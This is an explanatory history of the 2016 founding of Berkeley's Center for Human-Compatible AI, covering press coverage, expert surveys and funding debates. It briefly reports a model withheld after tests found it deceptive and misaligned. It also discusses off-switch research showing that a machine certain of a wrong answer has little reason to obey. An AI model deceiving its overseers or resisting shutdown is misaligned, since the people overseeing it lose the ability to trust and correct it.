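Ten years after the launch, Russell said publicly that perfect alignment was unattainable. His comments followed OpenAI's decision to scrap a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests had shown the model to be deceptive and misaligned in other ways, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, for which he was interviewed. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the interview, gives his reasoning in more detail. Russell said he had first used the term "alignment" for AI's goals in 2014 and now regretted it because it had led people to think that the only solution was a machine that knew exactly what they wanted. He also objected to the idea that developers could align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

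He had complained about the field's vocabulary before. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* he chose "preferences" over "values", because people who heard "values" suspected that scientists like him would choose a moral code for everyone else. He had meant "values" in the economist's sense, which covers anything a person might want, including the right pizza.

His diagnosis of the problem had barely changed since 2016. He told the Midas story again, and still blamed the practice of giving a machine a fixed objective and letting it work out how to achieve it. Nor does the cooperative game require perfect alignment, since the robot acts on its best estimate of *θ* and can go on learning. A machine that remains unsure can be safer for that reason. Suppose a robot gives its plan a 70 percent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30 percent chance of costing her 20. Going ahead is worth

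0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If the robot asks its owner first, and she stops the plan whenever it is bad, the expected value rises to 0.7 × 10 = 7. A robot that was certain of its plan would expect no benefit from asking. The advantage also depends on the owner's judgment. If she answered wrongly more than about 46 percent of the time, the robot would serve her better by ignoring her.

The 2026 remarks are harder to reconcile with the guarantee Russell described to Khan. If nobody can build a machine with an exact model of what people want, any guarantee has to cover how the machine behaves while its model is partly wrong. The launch coverage did not explain this. Russell's proposed remedy had also shifted toward regulation. He called for governments to certify AI models before they reach the market, and compared them to passenger aircraft, which need long trials and a safety certificate before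 entering service. Trials provide weaker evidence than the formal proofs he had asked for in 2016, but a regulator could require trials of systems companies were already building.

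## How the press, AI researchers and effective altruists responded

Reporters who covered the launch had little of this technical detail, and they gave readers very different ideas of the danger CHAI was founded to prevent.

### The press

On 30 August, the Guardian published *The Rise of Robots* (Solon, 2016) under a headline that dismissed "evil AI" and called the real risk "far more insidious". CHAI lists the article among its news. The headline fits Russell's view of the problem, which he illustrates with the story of King Midas, in which nobody means any harm.

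Khan discussed CHAI alongside the Center on Artificial Intelligence for Social Solutions, which the University of Southern California (USC) announced the same week. The USC center brought together the university's schools of engineering and social work, and planned to apply existing AI to present-day problems. One of its directors, the AI researcher Milind Tambe, had already used AI to help rangers reduce poaching and to help security officials at Los Angeles airport catch more weapons and drugs. He and his co-director, the social work scientist Eric Rice, were trying to slow the spread of HIV by identifying key people in the social networks of homeless young people.

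Khan described USC's outlook as "perpendicular" to Berkeley's and gave USC seven paragraphs to Berkeley's four. She also wrote that, according to experts she did not name, the overthrow of humanity by AI was nowhere on the horizon. The subject divides less cleanly into a practical half at USC and a speculative half at Berkeley than her article could easily lead a reader to think. A program that chooses which teenagers should pass on health advice also needs an objective, and if it counts only how many people hear the message, it may neglect isolated people at greater risk.

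Inverse ran the most alarming headline, about how the center could prevent a "military A.I. apocalypse". In his introduction, Carmichael wrote that Berkeley had joined the institutions trying to stop "malevolent" AI from destroying humanity. Selman, whom he interviewed, was much calmer, and said that with proper precautions and research, people could make sure AI was beneficial. He brought up the military only after Carmichael asked him to "adopt a doomsayer perspective" and describe the most likely disaster. The most concrete risk he saw was an arms race in autonomous weapons between hostile countries. He added that many researchers thought the risk from AI was manageable, and he looked forward to live translation between Chinese and English and to household robots that would let old people stay in their homes.

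"If both sides develop this technology, nobody is ahead," Selman said of the arms race. Some invented numbers show why countries might build the weapons anyway. Suppose that being the only side with autonomous weapons is worth 3 to a country, that facing them without any of its own costs it 3, and that building them costs 1. A country's results are then:

| | The other country builds | The other country does not |
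|---|---|---|
| It builds | −1 | 2 |
| It does not build | −3 | 0 |

Each country does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and end up at −1. Both would have had 0 if neither had built. Selman hoped countries would see this and reach an agreement, as they had over biological weapons.

Value alignment would not solve this problem, because a weapon that does exactly what its government wants can still contribute to an arms race. The center had not proposed to work on the apocalypse in the headline, and none of the four research topics on Open Philanthropy's grant page concerns weapons or treaties.

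Hays (2016), in *Scientists attempt to teach robots human values*, took a similar angle for the news agency UPI on 8 September, opening with nightmare scenarios of "corrupted human-killing computers". Selman was partly responsible for the angle in this case. Hays took his quotations from a news release, and Steele's article for Cornell also quotes Selman as saying that if people structure machines' decisions properly, "the horrors we've seen in the movies won't happen." Hays wrote that Selman had helped Tesla with its self-driving technology, whereas Steele had mentioned only Elon Musk's funding.

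Hays also asked whether a car with no better option should hit a dog or a group of schoolchildren. Few people would hesitate, but the car has to make the same choice even if its designers never thought to write it down. Halpern suggested that machines could learn what to do in such cases from people's behavior. Hays compared this with work at Georgia Tech, where scientists were using fairy tales to teach robots values.

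Inside Philanthropy, which writes for and about donors, focused more on who should fund the work. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* argued for private funding because the field was risky and had few other funders, because it was changing so fast that a flexible donor might serve it better than a government, and because companies had a profit motive to race ahead. The launch supports the point about flexibility, since Open Philanthropy acted months before the National Science Foundation could.

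By the article's count, Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million to work on AI risk, nearly three-quarters of it through the CHAI grant. The article also predicted that large grants would weaken what it called the "Terminator Factor", the habit of joking about killer robots when AI risk comes up. The early results were mixed, as Carmichael cited the $5.5 million grant and warned of malevolent AI in the same introduction.

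### AI researchers

Khan, Carmichael and Hays quoted only members of CHAI about the center. No AI researcher outside CHAI and the existing safety groups is known to have published a reaction to the launch. This is weak evidence of indifference, since professors seldom comment in print when a colleague opens a research center.

Researchers and writers debated the ideas behind the center that year. In April, four months before the launch, Elkus (2016) argued in *How to Be Good* that nobody can teach human values to AI, and named Russell among those who wanted AI to be "provably aligned" with those values.

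A larger dispute began in September, when Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published a survey article in MIT Technology Review. He had asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, when they thought that superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them replied, or 41 percent of those he asked:

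| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. He was mainly arguing against the book *Superintelligence* by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had relied on his own surveys.

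Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which defends Bostrom and does not mention CHAI. They pointed out that Etzioni's survey had asked only about dates. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the people who were not worried. They wrote that the same figures could have supported a headline that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable.

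Bostrom had asked about the threat directly in a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This is better evidence about worry than Etzioni's question could provide, but it does not show how many feared extinction, because the 15 percent also includes less severe outcomes, such as mass unemployment.

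Etzioni also complained that people who warned of doom often ignored the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this to telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because electricity might become cheap. Their argument was stronger, since a benefit is no reason to ignore a risk that might be avoidable.

The two sides disagreed less about dates than their headlines suggest. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. Someone who accepted the 10 percent figure and put most of the remaining probability on later dates would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. That survey was about superintelligence, which is not quite the same as transformative AI, but a funder could have accepted all its figures and still paid for CHAI.

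Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a timescale of 50 or 100 years or more, but that it was not urgent. The same article noted that the AI programs of the time routinely failed an eighth-grade science test, which later systems have passed.

The disagreement was therefore about when to start. A student who began a doctorate at CHAI at 25 in 2017 would turn 65 in 2057. If Etzioni's timescale was right, most of the center's first students would have retired before anyone needed their work, and the center could have been funded later. Karnofsky's timescale implied at least a one in ten chance that their work would be needed by the time they were in their mid-forties. Waiting would do little harm if Etzioni is right but could do great harm if he is wrong, which favors starting early even for someone who thinks his timescale is more likely.

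In a response dated 2 November, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed with Dafoe and Russell that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data. He wrote that "time will tell" about the rest.

### Effective altruists and safety groups

The warmest public welcome came from the Future of Life Institute. On 31 August, Conn congratulated Russell on the institute's website and published a statement in which he described the project as "a serious attack" on what Bostrom had called "the essential task of our age". The institute was not neutral, since it was one of Russell's funders and he sat on its scientific advisory board.

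Effective altruists learned very little about CHAI from newsletters. *EA Newsletter* (2016), which went to 11,259 subscribers on 2 September, gave the grant one sentence among its updates from organizations, next to a grant for work on field-testing gene drives against malaria. MIRI also gave it one sentence in its own newsletter, describing CHAI as an academic institute for AI safety research. Neither newsletter assessed whether the center was a good use of $5.5 million.

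In December 2016, an effective altruist compared AI safety organizations for other donors by weighing each group's research from that year against its budget. CHAI had no research to judge, because the publications on its website appeared to predate it. The reviewer thought the center had a good chance of doing good work but advised donors to wait. The reviewer reasoned that if CHAI could not produce much in a year with over $5 million, more money was unlikely to help, and if it could, donors could reconsider it then. The reviewer did allow for one exception, that a center might need a certain size before it could work well at all. Most of the reviewer's own donations went to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

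The reviewer reached a similar verdict a year later, and thought that CHAI's research was good and its team promising, but understood that it was not looking for more money and gave it none. Two papers available by then studied whether a robot that is unsure what people want will let them switch it off. The reviewer doubted that they showed such obedience arising "naturally", at least as strongly as safety would require. A machine almost certain of a wrong answer, like the one in the fruit example, would have little reason to obey.

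Another effective altruist drew a different lesson from the grant and decided to give to MIRI. He had thought its abstract research less pressing than building a field with ties to mainstream AI, but by late 2016 CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI were all helping to build that field. For donors like these two, Open Philanthropy's funding of CHAI was a reason to give their own money to someone else. Those decisions may have been sensible individually, but they also help explain why CHAI remained so dependent on one funder.

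Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, said in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* in September 2026 that its early bets on AI had "aged really well", citing recent progress in the field. That progress is good evidence that Open Philanthropy chose an important subject, but much weaker evidence about any one grant, because AI would have advanced just as fast if CHAI had wasted the money.

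### The comparison with MIRI

On 6 September, a week after the launch, MIRI (2016) reported that Open Philanthropy would give it $500,000 over the coming year, its largest grant so far. MIRI called the funder's early work on AI promising and gave the grant to Russell as one example. In an online question session the following month, MIRI (2016) cited the interests of Russell's research group as one sign that its own researchers were working on the right problems. Some of its staff also said they would think MIRI less important if universities and companies took over its research, but they did not expect that to happen by default.

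Other people cited the new center when criticizing MIRI. In October, a commenter named Gregory replied to a fundraising appeal that MIRI had posted on the EA Forum. He wrote that Open Philanthropy remained unconvinced of the quality of MIRI's papers, even though it had commissioned outside academics to review them and one of its staff had spent over 100 hours on them. He thought the size of its grant to MIRI confirmed this, because Open Philanthropy had given $1.1 million to the Future of Life Institute and $5.5 million to the Berkeley center.

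Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, agreed that the grant was not an endorsement. He conceded that two of the papers were technically unimpressive, and said that the proof in one had taken less than a week. He thought they were valuable because they led to "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. He blamed much of the poor review on his own failure to explain MIRI's reasoning. Gregory thought it more likely that the research was simply not very good. Soares did not address the comparison with CHAI.

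He could have pointed out that the two grants covered different periods. In total CHAI received about 11 times as much as MIRI, but its money had to last five years:

| Grant from Open Philanthropy | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1.11 million |
| MIRI, 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.5 million |
| MIRI, 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25 million |

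In 2016, CHAI's grant was worth about 2.2 times as much per year as MIRI's. MIRI already had other donors, and its $500,000 grant equaled 29 percent of its budget of about $1.75 million, whereas CHAI's grant was for starting a new center.

Gregory's broader point still holds after the correction. A promise of five years is a sign of confidence, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it had funded MIRI despite "strong reservations" about its research. Because it found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, it also arranged an extensive review of five of MIRI's best papers and results. Its account of the CHAI grant describes conversations with Russell but mentions no such review. Russell's reputation evidently gave Open Philanthropy some of the assurance that it sought from MIRI's papers.

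The gap lasted until 2017, when Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with the three-year grant in the table, which paid about an eighth more per year than CHAI's. Gregory had bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000, at even odds, that the funder's next review of MIRI would be no more favorable than the first. He lost, and Shulman chose MIRI to receive the money.
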